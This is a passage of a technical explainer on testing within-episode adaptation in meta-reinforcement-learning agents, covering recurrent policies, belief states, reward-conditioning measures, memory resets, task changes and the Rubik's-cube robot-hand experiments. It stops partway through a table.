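# Testing whether reinforcement learning agents adapt within an episode: memory ablation, task changes and history-blind baselines

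## What does it mean for an agent to adapt within an episode?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives an observation from its environment, takes an action and collects a reward, which is a number. Training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has seen into an action. In most current work, a neural network computes the policy, and training changes the network's weights, the strengths of the connections between its units, by small amounts over very many tries. According to *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016), mastering a single Atari game this way took nearly 40 days of unbroken play, while a human player needed about two hours.

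An agent with memory can get around this. Suppose we train one on thousands of two-armed slot machines, with the better arm varying from machine to machine, then freeze its weights and give it a new machine. The weights can't record which arm of the new machine is better, but the agent may still try both and settle on the better one after a few pulls, because its memory carries the outcomes forward. This is adaptation, a change in behaviour during an episode, with frozen weights, that makes the policy fit the current task better. Meta-reinforcement learning is training that aims to produce it.

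An agent can also appear to adapt when it does not. To tell the difference, experimenters wipe or swap the agent's memory, change the task while it is acting, tamper with the rewards it observes, or compare it with an agent that cannot access its own past.

### The recurrent policy

The memory usually sits in a recurrent neural network, which feeds part of its own activity back to itself at the next time step. Write o(t) for everything the network receives at step t, and h(t) for its hidden state, the activations it carries over from the step before. Two rules then describe the agent:

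h(t+1) = f(h(t), o(t))

a(t) is drawn from π(· | o(t), h(t))

The function f updates the memory, and π assigns a probability to every possible action. Both depend on the weights. In a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, the hidden state consists of two vectors, the hidden vector and the cell vector, so wiping the memory requires wiping both.

The state h(1) depends on the starting value h(0) and on o(0), and h(2) depends on those and on o(1), so by step t the hidden state is a function of every earlier input. The agent can therefore act differently at two moments when it receives the same observation. But it will not necessarily do so, because training may produce an f that discards most of its input, and the two equations do not require the hidden state to carry useful information about the task.

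The weights also change much more slowly than the hidden state. According to the survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the weights of such an agent change only once every K tries at a task, while the hidden state adapts quickly throughout those tries. At test time the weights are fixed, and the hidden state is the only part of the agent that still changes.

### The training set-up of 2016

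In 2016, Duan's group at Berkeley and OpenAI and another group at DeepMind arrived at nearly the same training method. *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) describes the DeepMind version. The experimenter draws a task at random from a distribution of related tasks and resets the agent's hidden state to its starting value. The agent then acts for a number of steps, and at each step its network receives its previous action and the resulting reward along with the ordinary observation. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the total reward, and the cycle repeats with another task. For the test, the experimenter freezes the weights and draws fresh tasks, again resetting the hidden state at the start of each.

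The two papers use the word "episode" differently. Wang and colleagues use it for the span over which the task stays fixed and the agent keeps its memory. Duan and colleagues call that span a "trial" and use "episode" for a single run through, say, a maze. Such a run is better called an attempt, meaning one try at the task within an episode in Wang and colleagues' sense. After an attempt, the environment restarts but the agent keeps its memory. The task parameters are the quantities that vary between episodes, such as which arm gives a reward or where the target is.

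Duan's agents kept their hidden state from one attempt to the next and lost it when the task changed. They also received a flag marking the end of each attempt. They were trained to maximise reward over the whole episode, which gave them a reason to spend part of an early attempt exploring.

The training method worked well on slot-machine problems, known as bandits. Wang's group trained agents on 20,000 episodes of 100 pulls each, with two arms whose payout probabilities were drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. On new machines, with their weights frozen, the agents lost less reward than two standard algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, but more than the Gittins index, which computes the Bayes-optimal choice. The plotted result averages the best five of 100 training configurations, so it shows the method's potential more than its typical performance.

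Duan's group found similar results. With five arms and ten pulls, their agent earned 6.7 on average, against 6.6 for Gittins and 5.0 for random choice. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it earned 438.9, against 463.7 for Gittins. When they trained the same architecture to imitate the Gittins player, it caught up with Gittins. So the network could represent the better policy, but reinforcement learning had failed to find it.

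### Hidden tasks, visible tasks and belief

A task is hidden if the agent has to infer its parameters from experience. In one of Wang's bandits, for example, one arm gives a reward with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25, and a coin toss at the start of the episode decides which is which. The agent can only find out by pulling the arms.

If a lamp stays lit above the better arm, the task becomes visible, meaning that an observation reveals its parameters, and an agent without memory can play it perfectly. If the lamp flashes only at the first step, the agent needs memory, but only to remember which arm the lamp marked. Past rewards give it no further information about which arm is better. Wiping this agent's memory would still make its score collapse, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that it had been learning from its rewards.

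In a hidden task, what the history says about the parameters can be written as a probability distribution over them, the belief state. Call the parameters ψ, the agent's observation x and its reward r. Bayes' rule updates the belief b after each step:

b(t+1)(ψ) ∝ b(t)(ψ) × P(r(t), x(t+1) | x(t), a(t), ψ)

Each candidate value of ψ gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted what just happened. An ideal observer is a reference agent that updates its beliefs this way and acts on them.

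For the 0.75/0.25 bandit, the calculation reduces to a single count, n. It starts at zero, rises by one after each win on the left arm or loss on the right, and falls by one after each loss on the left or win on the right. The probability that the left arm is better is 3ⁿ / (3ⁿ + 1), which is 0.5 at the start, 0.75 after one outcome favouring the left arm, and 0.9 after two. The order of the pulls doesn't matter. Both arms are equally informative, so the best policy pulls left when n is positive and right when it is negative. A hidden state that carried only n would be enough for perfect play.

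Duan's group pointed out that their set-up is a partially observable decision problem in which the agent cannot see which task it faces, and they traced the idea back to control theory of 1960. They argued that when different tasks call for different strategies, the agent must act on its belief about which task it is in. The comparison with Bayes has a basis in theory. *Meta-learned models of cognition* draws on results showing that meta-learning can construct Bayes-optimal learning algorithms, though this doesn't guarantee that a given training run has done so.

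Acting well on a belief sometimes means giving up immediate reward to find out what the task is, rather than betting on the likeliest one. Another of Wang's bandits had eleven arms and lasted five pulls. One of the first ten arms gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh gave between 0.1 and 1, and the amount encoded which arm was the good one (0.2 meant arm two). Pulling the eleventh arm first earns 0.55 on average, against 1.4 for any other arm, but the agent can then earn 5 on each of the remaining four pulls, for an expected total of 20.55. Searching the first ten arms one by one earns 11 on average. The trained agent pulled the informative arm once and then went straight to the good arm.

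Its behaviour also exposes a trap in a formula that circulates in this literature. Conjecture's *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023), a post from an AI safety company, credits Ortega and colleagues (2019) with showing that training pushes the agent's policy towards

P(a(t) | history) = ∫ P(a(t) | ψ, history) P(ψ | history) dψ

where a(t) is the optimal action. This is an average, over all the tasks the agent might be in, of what would be right in each. Read literally, with "optimal" meaning optimal for someone who knew ψ, the formula describes Thompson sampling, and a Thompson sampler would never touch the eleventh arm, because nobody who already knew the target would pull it. Wang's agent did pull it. A reward-maximising agent has to weigh each action by the total reward it leads to, including whatever the information will earn later.

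In this example, the weights and hidden state store different information. The informative arm was number eleven in every episode, so the agent could learn that fact in its weights. The target moved between episodes, so the agent could only hold its location in the hidden state.

### What training has to supply

Conjecture lists four conditions for an agent of this kind to emerge. The agent needs observations that correlate with reward, or it cannot represent whether it is getting closer to anything valuable. It needs observations that correlate with its past actions, or it cannot work out whether those actions helped. It needs persistent memory so that it can refine its estimate of the task as evidence comes in. It must also train on a distribution of tasks, because a fixed sequence of actions would be enough for a single task.

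The wording on reward is deliberately loose because the agent doesn't need the reward itself as an input, only something that correlates with it. In Duan's mazes the target was a red block, so an agent could see through its camera when it had reached the target. In a bandit there is nothing to look at, so the network can get the outcome of a pull only through the reward input. Actions don't have to be an input either. Wang's agents received their last action directly, but a robot can often see what its arm has just done.

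Conjecture argued that these conditions are the default in reinforcement learning, and that such adaptation is therefore close to inevitable in most interesting settings. On this view, even a single maze counts as a distribution of tasks if the agent starts from a random position or chooses its actions partly at random. An agent without internal memory can sometimes store information in the environment and read it back later.

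All four conditions can hold when the task is visible to the agent and memory of past rewards is useless. For example, a random starting position that the agent can see gives it no reason to consult its history. The parameters must also be hidden, affect which action is best, and be discoverable early enough in the episode for the agent to benefit. Even then, training sometimes produces no adaptation. In Wang's test of one-shot learning with pairs of pictures, only 43% of the better architecture's training runs reached ceiling performance, at the best settings the group had found.

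### Learning, or conditioning on observations?

People disagree about whether adapting within an episode counts as learning. Conjecture conceded that the boundary between a learned learning algorithm and an agent "merely adapting during a task" is blurred, and mentioned earlier forum debates on the point.

One such exchange grew out of an interview with Matthew Botvinick, a DeepMind neuroscientist and co-author of Wang's paper. He described how training one learning algorithm had produced a second, unplanned one. A forum author wrote this up as a sign that trained systems may develop learning algorithms that nobody designed. Wang's group described it the same way in 2016, saying that the recurrent network comes to implement its own reinforcement learning procedure, which can differ sharply from the one that trained it.

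A commenter schooled in reinforcement learning objected that this was elementary theory. The best policy for a bandit has to depend on past rewards, so a training algorithm that finds good policies will find one that does. The commenter argued that seeing this happen should not change anyone's views about AI, and that in other contexts people call it conditioning on observations, or just adaptation. When pressed, the commenter accepted both descriptions, but still objected to treating the result as surprising and to inferring from good behaviour what kind of computation the weights encode, in particular whether the network searches through possible plans.

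The post's author replied that experienced machine learning researchers had described the result as a separate algorithm, and pointed to an experiment that seemed to show how that algorithm worked. In this experiment, the "two-step task", each first move usually leads to one of two places and occasionally to the other, and one of the places gives rewards far more often. Suppose a move leads to the less likely place and is rewarded. A player who repeats rewarded moves will make the same move again, while a player who understands the layout will switch. Wang's agent switched, although the algorithm that trained it used no model of the environment. But Wang and colleagues also warned that a system without such a model can produce the same pattern if it represents its situation suitably, and they suspected that their own network worked that way, which supports the critic on this point.

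Another participant suggested that the network might be following a trivial rule, such as mostly choosing whichever option had recently given the most reward. The reply was that these networks track the quantities a Bayesian would need. For the 0.75/0.25 bandit, these descriptions can both be true, because keeping the running count n is a very simple rule and also exact Bayesian inference. Behaviour on that task therefore cannot show whether "heuristic" or "learning algorithm" is the right label.

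The tests can go ahead without settling this disagreement. Both camps accept that the agent's actions in a hidden task should depend on its experience, and that with frozen weights this dependence must run through the hidden state or through something left behind in the environment. If an experimenter wipes h(t) at the fiftieth pull and the agent goes back to guessing, that result holds whatever the process is called.

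### Why a rising score is not enough

The most common evidence that an agent adapts is a score curve that rises during an episode, but how much this proves depends on the task.

In the 0.75/0.25 bandit, any policy that ignores its history, even one that varies its choices on a fixed schedule, picks the better arm half the time on average. It therefore earns an average of 0.5 on every pull, from the first to the hundredth. If the reward per pull, averaged over many episodes, climbs towards 0.75 during the episode, the agent must be using past rewards, because they are the only input that gives it information about the arms.

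In most tasks, though, the score can rise during an episode even if the agent has inferred nothing about the task parameters. A running robot starts from a standstill, so its speed rises over the first second whatever the terrain. An agent that has picked up an object scores better from then on because the object is in its hand, and this progress is stored in the environment rather than in the agent's memory. A parameter that was out of sight at the start may come into view, so the agent can observe it directly. Wang's bandit agents also received the current time step as an input, which lets an agent follow a schedule that suits every task in the distribution equally. The hidden state may also need a few steps to settle from its starting value before the network controls anything well.

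Duan's maze experiment is stronger evidence than most, because the environment restarts between attempts and only the hidden state carries over. The agents trained on small mazes with two attempts per episode. In the test, on mazes they had not met, they had up to five. These are the average numbers of steps in successful attempts:

| Attempt | Small mazes | Large mazes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.4 | 180.1 |
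| 2 | 39.1 | 151.8 |
| 3 | 42.6 | 169.3 |
| 4 | 43.5 | 162.3 |
| 5 | 43.9 | 169.3 |

The second attempt was about a quarter shorter in the small mazes and about a sixth shorter in the large ones. These figures leave out failed attempts, but that can hardly explain the drop in the small mazes, where the agents succeeded more than 99% of the time. Duan and colleagues took the shorter second attempts as a sign that the agent used information from the first. They reported that it usually remembered where the target had been and used that on the second attempt, but occasionally forgot and searched again. The figures also come from their best training run, and performance varied greatly between runs.

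Their reading is probably right, but the averages alone do not establish it. The agent also received a flag when an attempt ended, so it could have searched more hastily on every second attempt, in any maze. If it did remember the target, it may have remembered seeing a red block, regardless of the reward. That would be adaptation but not reward-conditioning, which requires past rewards themselves to change what the agent does. Moving the target between attempts without changing the hidden state would test memory better, because an agent that remembers should head for the old location, while one that merely hurries should take about as long as before.

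## What would show that past rewards drive the behaviour?

We cannot tell from step counts whether Duan's agents remembered a red block or a reward. The difference is easier to study in a toy task, because we can write the agents ourselves and know in advance what drives their behaviour.

An episode consists of ten pulls on two arms. One arm always pays 1 and the other always pays 0, and a fair coin decides which is which before the episode starts. A cue, say a lamp above the paying arm, may also give the answer away. Four agents play:

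- Agent R learns from reward. It starts with a random arm, stores whichever arm pays, and switches after a zero. It takes no notice of the lamp.
- Agent C sees the cue on the first step only. It remembers the marked arm, pulls it throughout and ignores its rewards.
- Agent V sees the cue at every step and pulls the marked arm, so it has no use for memory.
- Agent F always pulls the left arm.

All four agents receive their previous action and previous reward as inputs, as Wang's agents did, whether or not they use them. R averages 9.5 per episode, because its first pull is a guess and the other nine are right. C and V earn 10 per episode. F earns 10 in half of its episodes and 0 in the other half, for an average of 5. R is the only agent that learns from reward, but it scores lower than C and V, which ignore reward.

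### Four claims

Anyone who says that past rewards drive an agent's behaviour, and that this is how it adapts, is making four claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. The agent uses memory: with the current input held fixed, a different hidden state leads to different action probabilities.
2. The memory it uses holds information about the task parameters.
3. That information came from past rewards.
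4. Using it raises the return, the total reward the agent earns over the episode.

All of this is true of R. C uses its memory, which records which arm gives the reward, but that information came from a lamp, not from past rewards. V and F use no memory, although V scores as well as C.

Other agents reach different points on the list. An agent that pulls left five times and then right five times uses memory to keep count, but the count carries no information about which arm gives rewards, and the agent earns exactly 5. An agent that does the reverse of R, switching after a 1 and repeating after a 0, uses information from past rewards but earns 0.5.

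Scores alone can't even show that an agent uses its memory. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) tested two agents that had to choose which way to turn at the end of a corridor. A grass or sand tile at the start indicated which way the reward lay, but the agents could see only one tile around themselves, so the cue was out of sight by the time they had to choose. One agent had an LSTM and the other had no internal memory, yet both chose correctly in at least 97% of runs. The agent without memory did so by walking along the wall on the correct side, so that its position preserved the cue. When the experimenters pushed each agent to the opposite wall midway, the LSTM agent still chose correctly 99.6% of the time, but the other agent's success rate fell to 10.7% after grass and 0.4% after sand.

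To find out whether a hidden state holds task information, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a task parameter from the activations. In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025), Kuo, Dabney and colleagues describe how several groups have read belief states out of recurrent agents this way, but they object that decoding measures only a correlation. A tiny network in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates the problem. It takes three numbers, i, j and k, and its three hidden units compute i + j, i + j + k and k. The output copies the second unit. A probe can read i + j perfectly from the first unit and k perfectly from the third, but neither unit influences the output.

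Likewise, if F were a recurrent network, its rewards would still affect its hidden state, and a probe might recover which arm is rewarded even though F always pulls left. A probe might succeed even on an untrained network. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues learned mappings between the hidden state of an LSTM and the state of a Bayes-optimal player in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. In bandit tasks, the mapping was often about as accurate for untrained networks as for trained ones. They suspect that a large random network maps almost every input history to a different hidden state, and so records its inputs without using them.

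The same problem arises in work on language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists several ways a probe can succeed misleadingly: it may pick up a feature that merely correlates with the target, later layers may never use what it decodes, or it may be flexible enough to fit noise. One remedy, introduced in *Amnesic Probing* (2020), is to delete the information the probe relies on and see how the behaviour changes. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), *Amnesic Probing* showed that a probe's accuracy need not track how much the task depends on that information. Deletion is a much better test than a plain probe, but it would still not distinguish R from C, because both store the paying arm and would perform worse if an experimenter deleted it.

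A second experiment by Déletang and colleagues tested whether an agent gets its information from the reward or from something else. The agent had to collect a pill at one end of a T-shaped maze. In the basic set-up, the pill lay to the left whenever the floor was sand and to the right whenever it was grass. One agent had trained only on those two combinations, and another had trained on all four. Both collected the pill about 99% of the time. When the experimenters then varied the pill's position independently of the floor, the agent trained on all four combinations still found it 99.6% of the time. The other found it about half the time, because it had been following the floor.

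The reward in that maze is a pill the agent has yet to collect, so the result doesn't bear on past rewards. But R and C raise the same problem. As long as the lamp and the rewards agree, nobody can tell which of them an agent follows, so an experimenter has to make them disagree.

### Reward-conditioning, defined

Wang and colleagues wrote their policy as a function of everything that has happened in the episode so far:

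H(t) = x(0), a(0), r(0), …, x(t−1), a(t−1), r(t−1), x(t)

Here x stands for observations, a for actions and r for rewards. Now keep every observation and every action, replace the rewards with different ones, and call the result H′(t). The agent shows reward-conditioning if, for some such pair of histories,

π(· | H(t)) ≠ π(· | H′(t))

We can apply this to the four agents after a single pull to the left. R pulls left again with probability 1 if the reward input is 1, and with probability 0 if it is 0. The reward input does not affect what C, V or F does next.

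Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, calls this kind of influence a controlled direct effect, meaning that changing one variable changes another while the experimenter holds everything else at chosen values. He illustrates direct effects with an American court ruling on discrimination, in which the question is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race or sex and everything else had been the same. Here the past rewards correspond to the employee's race or sex, and the next action corresponds to the employer's decision. The comparison is far easier to make in simulation than in court. With the simulator that Déletang and colleagues describe, an experimenter can rewind a run to any step, change one component and start a new branch with the same random seed.

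The definition is deliberately narrow and requires only that past rewards make some difference to the agent's actions, however small or useless. An untrained network with a reward input will usually meet it, because almost any change to the input slightly changes the output. A claim that the influence of past rewards raises the return therefore needs separate evidence.

The definition also concerns only the reward that the agent receives as a separate input. If the screen displays a running score, the observations show the outcome too. An agent that uses the score and ignores the reward input learns from outcomes but doesn't meet the definition. An experimenter who changes only the reward input will wrongly conclude that outcomes don't affect the agent's behaviour.

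Some altered histories could never occur. In the two-armed task, for example, an arm cannot give a reward of 1 on one pull and 0 on the next. Such a history is off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the network's training, so the network's response to it may reveal little about how it normally behaves. Where possible, both histories in the comparison should be ones that the task could produce.

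### Two measures

The definition gives a yes or a no. To get a size, we can measure how far apart the two sets of action probabilities lie, for instance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(H, H′) = Σₐ π(a | H) log [ π(a | H) / π(a | H′) ]

The divergence is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they separate. A network that has learned to play roughly like R might pull left again with probability 0.99 after a 1 and 0.01 after a 0, which gives a divergence of 0.98 × ln 99, or about 4.5 nats. For R itself the divergence is infinite, because R never repeats a pull after a 0. The Jensen–Shannon divergence stays finite because it compares each distribution with the average of the two, and R scores the maximum of one bit. C, V and F score zero on both measures.

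Alternatively, we can let the agent play on with altered reward inputs and count what it really earns:

ΔJ = J(true reward inputs) − J(altered reward inputs)

where J is the expected return. The altered numbers reach only the agent's input. The arms pay out as before, and J counts the true payments.

The change in return is easier to obtain because it doesn't require holding a history fixed, but it mixes the direct effect of the reward with the effects of everything that follows. One false reward changes the next pull, which brings a different outcome. That outcome enters the hidden state and affects the following pull, so the histories of the two runs soon diverge.

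R-once, a variant of R, chooses an arm based on its first outcome and never revises that choice. With true rewards, both agents earn 9.5. If we falsify only the first reward input, both choose the wrong arm on pull two, so the divergence there is one bit for each. R gets a true reward of zero on that pull, switches arms and chooses correctly from pull three onwards. It averages 8.5, a loss of 1. R-once stays on the wrong arm to the end and averages 0.5, a loss of 9. The difference in return comes entirely from whether the agent uses later rewards to correct itself.

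The change in return is what Pearl calls a total effect, the quantity that an ordinary randomised experiment measures. It doesn't show how much of the effect came through each causal path. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, developed a way to split total effects in sequential decisions. In one of their simulated cases, a clinician and an AI treat a patient with sepsis and the treatment fails. If the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10, the patient would have had an 82% chance of recovery. They calculated that 45.6% of this effect ran through the clinician's and the AI's later actions, and 54.4% through the change in the patient's condition.

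An agent can also condition on reward without changing its expected return. In the earlier bandit, where the arms give a reward with probability 0.75 and 0.25, an agent might pull left once and right once. If both pulls win or both lose, the running count is zero and the arms are equally likely to be the better one. An agent that then picks left after two wins and right after two losses is conditioning on reward, but its expected return is the same as if it ignored the rewards at that point.

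Mikulik and colleagues compared trained bandit agents with Bayes-optimal ones by total reward rather than action probabilities. Several policies can be optimal at once, so two agents may act differently and both play perfectly. They used the divergence between probabilities only for prediction tasks. Total reward was the right measure of how well the agents played, but the divergence between action probabilities is better for testing whether past rewards influence the next action, because that test changes only the past rewards.

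Experiments on language models show that a model can see the rewards for its past attempts without doing better because of them. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, put a model's earlier attempts at a programming problem into its prompt, each with its reward, and asked for another attempt. When each new attempt was added to the prompt, altering the rewards could also change which attempts the model saw later. So they ran a control that used the same five attempts in every condition and changed only the reward labels. True rewards beat all three alternatives (flipped rewards, random rewards and an empty prompt) in only 14 of 360 problem-model pairs.

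Yet the model they examined most closely did respond to the labels. Marking its worst attempt as its best made it more likely to reproduce that attempt, raising the average log-probability per token by 0.058, compared with 0.416 from including the attempt in the prompt at all. The model was conditioning on reward, but with very little benefit. This may not hold everywhere, since *Reward Is Enough* (2025) reported that language models did worse when every reward in the prompt was missing or zero. These models also had not been trained like Wang's agents, for which reading rewards correctly helped in every training episode.

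### The four agents under six conditions

Experimenters seldom measure divergence on a fixed history. More often they disturb the agent or the task and look at the score. A reset returns the hidden state to its starting value mid-episode. A transplant replaces it with one recorded in another episode. A task change alters the task parameters and leaves the hidden state alone, while a reward intervention alters only the reward numbers that the agent receives. The results on trained networks come under "What does resetting, shuffling or replacing the hidden state show?", "What does changing the task partway through an episode show?" and "What happens when only the rewards are altered?". For R, C, V and F we can work out the expected scores exactly:

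| Condition | R | C | V | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 9.5 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Reset after pull 5, previous action and reward inputs blanked | 9.0 | 7.5 | 10 | 5 |
| Reset after pull 5, those inputs left in | 9.5 | 7.5 | 10 | 5 |
| Memory and those inputs transplanted after pull 5 from an episode where the other arm pays | 8.5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Paying arm changed after pull 5, cue unchanged | 8.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
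| Reward input inverted from the start | 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

Before the reset that also blanks the inputs, R earns an average of 4.5 from its first five pulls and C earns 5. The reset returns R to its starting state, so it guesses again and earns another 4.5 on average. For C, the lamp is now dark, so it picks an arm at random and keeps it, earning an average of 2.5 over the remaining pulls.

Both scores drop, so both agents were using their memory. C ignores its rewards, yet its score falls five times as much as R's, so the size of the drop doesn't show which agent learns from its rewards. Whether the agent recovers afterwards does show this. Averaged over many episodes, R earns 0.5 on pull six and 1 on every later pull, whereas C stays at 0.5 to the end.

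Recovery counts as evidence of learning from reward here because either agent could find the paying arm again only by using rewards. If the lamp came back on at pull eight, a version of C that responded to it would recover too. A hidden state can also recover without any new inference about the task. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, trained recurrent agents by Duan's method on mazes and simple video games. Once an agent had settled into a task, its hidden state followed a closed loop and soon returned to that loop when they disturbed it. They attributed this to the regular stream of observations, which keeps pulling the network back. A full reset is a much larger disturbance than the tiny ones they used to measure this stability, but their result is a reason to check whether something other than reward could have restored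 the agent's behaviour.

If the experimenter resets the hidden state but leaves the previous action and reward in the input, R's score stays at 9.5. R is on the paying arm by pull five, so its input at pull six still shows which arm it pulled and that the arm paid 1. In this task, that is enough to identify the paying arm. The reset does not erase the whole history, because the latest reward reaches the policy through the current input o(t) and only the older ones depend on the hidden state. R's unchanged score could therefore be misread as evidence that it had no use for memory.

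The previous action can also leak information. C ignores it by design, but a trained network might have learned to follow the lamp once and then repeat its last action. Such an agent would score a perfect 10 despite this reset, without ever using a reward.

The transplant goes further than a reset because it gives the agent a specific false belief. R pulls the wrong arm on pull six, gets a zero, switches, and earns 4 from the last four pulls, for a total of 8.5. C switches to the wrong arm and stays there, so it earns nothing more. Both agents act on what the other episode stored, which is good evidence that the memory they use holds the task parameter. The experimenter has to transplant the two inputs along with the hidden state. Otherwise, R's latest true reward would immediately overwrite the false memory, and its score would not change.

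Changing the rewarded arm halfway through an episode gives R and C the same scores as the transplant did, because in both cases the stored arm is now the wrong one. V has no memory to go out of date, but its score still falls from 10 to 5 because it keeps following a lamp that now marks the wrong arm. If the lamp had moved with the reward, V would have kept its score of 10 and would have seemed to adapt instantly. F's average stays at 5, but F now earns exactly 5 in every episode instead of 10 or nothing.

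Inverting the rewards is the only change that affects R but not the other three. If R's first pull earns a reward, its input shows a 0, so it switches to the unrewarded arm, where its input shows a 1, and stays there. If the first pull earns nothing, the input shows a 1 and R never switches. R earns 1 in half of its episodes and 0 in the rest. The lamp, the arms and the memory all work as before, so only the reward input can explain the drop in R's earnings.

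Inverting the reward also has an advantage over removing it. If R's reward input always showed 0, R would switch on every pull and earn 5, the same as random play. A network confused by the missing input could score 5 too. To score 0.5, an agent has to pull the wrong arm consistently, which it can only do by acting on the false rewards. In this task the inverted rewards are in-distribution for R, because it would see the same rewards in an episode where the other arm paid. A trained network that relies on the lamp, however, would see a marked arm apparently paying nothing. That combination was absent from its training, and the network might do worse for that reason alone.

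Wang and colleagues removed the reward input from their bandit agents, and performance fell to chance even on the easiest version, with payout probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. It is unclear from their description whether they removed the input from trained agents or trained new ones without it, but this hardly matters in a bandit, because every policy scores at chance without that input. The result confirms that no other input was leaking the answer. Inverting the reward input would have tested whether the agents follow their rewards, because agents that do should then score below chance.

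## What happened when a robot hand's memory was wiped mid-task?

The classic memory-wiping test on a large trained network is in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019). The OpenAI team trained a network to turn a Rubik's cube with a single five-fingered hand, then reset the network's hidden state partway through the task and timed the moves that followed.

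Ordinary software chose the moves that would solve the puzzle, and the network had to carry them out without dropping the cube. A move was either a flip, which brings a different face to the top, or a rotation, which turns the top face by 90 degrees. On the real hand, the best policy completed a full scramble of 43 moves in two runs out of ten. For the memory tests, the team went back to the simulator, where 10,000 runs were practical.

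### Training in many versions of the physics

The network trained entirely in simulation. Because no simulator reproduces a real hand and cube exactly, the team varied the simulated physics from episode to episode. By the end of training, the cube's width ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres, its weight from 36 to 158 grams, and gravity from 6 to 14 m/s². Friction, motor strength, the delay between a command and the movement, and many other quantities also varied. The network received none of these task parameters as input.

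The team had set the parameter ranges by hand in earlier work, but now they used automatic domain randomization, which starts from a single version of the physics based on measurements of the real robot. It repeatedly picks one parameter, sets it to the edge of its current range, draws the others at random and counts how many moves the policy completes. After 240 counts for an edge, it takes the average. If the average is 20 or more, it moves the edge outwards by a small step, and if the average is 10 or less, it moves the edge back in. The cube policy trained on roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience this way.

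Akkaya and colleagues expected this variety to produce adaptation because a network of limited size cannot store a separate solution for every version of the physics, so it would have to identify which version it was in. OpenAI's companion post, *Solving Rubik’s Cube with a robot hand* (2019), added that no single robust policy works in all of the versions. The argument needs this second premise because, if one cautious way of holding the cube worked everywhere, the network could succeed without learning to identify the physics.

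The team's previous project, *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018), offers some support for it. They used the same kind of hand to turn a plain block. On the real robot, a policy with an LSTM completed a median of 13 successful turns in a row, while two versions without memory had medians of 3.5 and 3. When the team trained without randomised physics, the memoryless policy did just as well in simulation as the LSTM. Memory helped only when the physics varied, although this doesn't show what the LSTM was storing.

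The cube policy was also an LSTM, with 1,024 units. About every 0.08 seconds, it received noisy readings of the fingertip positions and the cube's position and orientation, along with the goal and the difference between the cube and the goal. It then chose a small movement for each of the hand's 20 controllable joints. Its inputs did not include velocities, the previous action or the reward.

### The prediction and the test

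Akkaya and colleagues used "meta-learning" narrowly, to mean learning about the dynamics, or the probability P(s(t+1) | s(t), a(t)) that an action in one state leads to a particular next state. They reasoned that if the policy does this during a run, its flips should get faster as it gathers information. Erasing that information or making it obsolete should slow the next flip, and then flips should get faster again. They expected the failure rate to follow the same pattern.

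Each run asked only for flips and continued until the 50th flip or a failure. A parallel set asked only for rotations. (The paper calls a run a "trial"; an undisturbed one is an episode.) After the 10th flip, and again after the 30th, the experimenters disturbed the run in one of three ways:

- They reset the hidden state and left the physics alone.
- They drew new values for all the randomised parameters, but left the hidden state and the positions of the hand and cube alone. This is a task change.
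- They disabled a random joint of the hand. This is also a task change, though a narrower one, because the cube itself behaves as before.

For comparison, they also ran the policy undisturbed and with a joint disabled from the beginning.

In the undisturbed runs, the first flip took about 5.6 seconds, and later flips got faster until they settled at about 4 seconds. Failures were also much more common early on.

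After a memory reset, the time per flip jumped and then fell again. Even at its peak, it was well below the time for the first flip, and the failure rate stayed close to zero. Changing the dynamics also slowed the hand and caused more failures than the reset did. Akkaya and colleagues suggested that the policy was still making movements suited to the old physics. Results for rotations were similar.

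Resetting the network's hidden state leaves the environment unchanged, so the jump that follows must come from what the network lost with that state. OpenAI's post attributed all the jumps to the network's strategy no longer working in the changed environment, but that explanation fits only the two task changes.

Disabling a joint had longer-lasting effects. When the joint was disabled from the start, the policy kept improving over all 50 flips but never performed as well as it did with an intact hand. When the joint was disabled midway, the failure rate jumped and then gradually declined, but the policy never performed quite as well as it did when the joint was disabled from the start.

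Akkaya and colleagues offered two explanations. The hidden state may have "locked in" information from the intact hand, which made it harder to adjust. (The section "What does changing the task partway through an episode show?" discusses why a confident agent is slow to revise.) Or the policy may simply have had less information, because the other runs had at least ten more flips of experience with a broken joint. If the second explanation is right, shifting one curve by ten flips should make the two roughly match. It's also possible that the break after the 30th flip came on top of the earlier one. In that case, the hand had two broken joints for the last 20 flips and would have lagged behind whatever its memory held.

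### Why they timed only the runs that reached 50 flips

The timing results leave out every run that failed before the 50th flip. This removes a serious confound, which Akkaya and colleagues explained in a footnote. Runs with difficult physics tend to fail early, so if they were included, the later flips would be averaged over runs with easier physics than the earlier flips. The average time per flip would then fall even if the policy never adapted.

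A made-up policy that learns nothing during a run shows how misleading this can be. Suppose half of the simulated worlds are easy, and there the policy takes 4 seconds per flip and never fails. In the other half, each flip takes 6 seconds and has a one in ten chance of ending the run. The experimenter draws a new world after the 10th and 30th flips. These are the average times for completed flips:

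| Flip | All runs still going | Only runs that reach 50 flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.95 s | 4.52 s |
| 10 | 4.52 s | 4.52 s |
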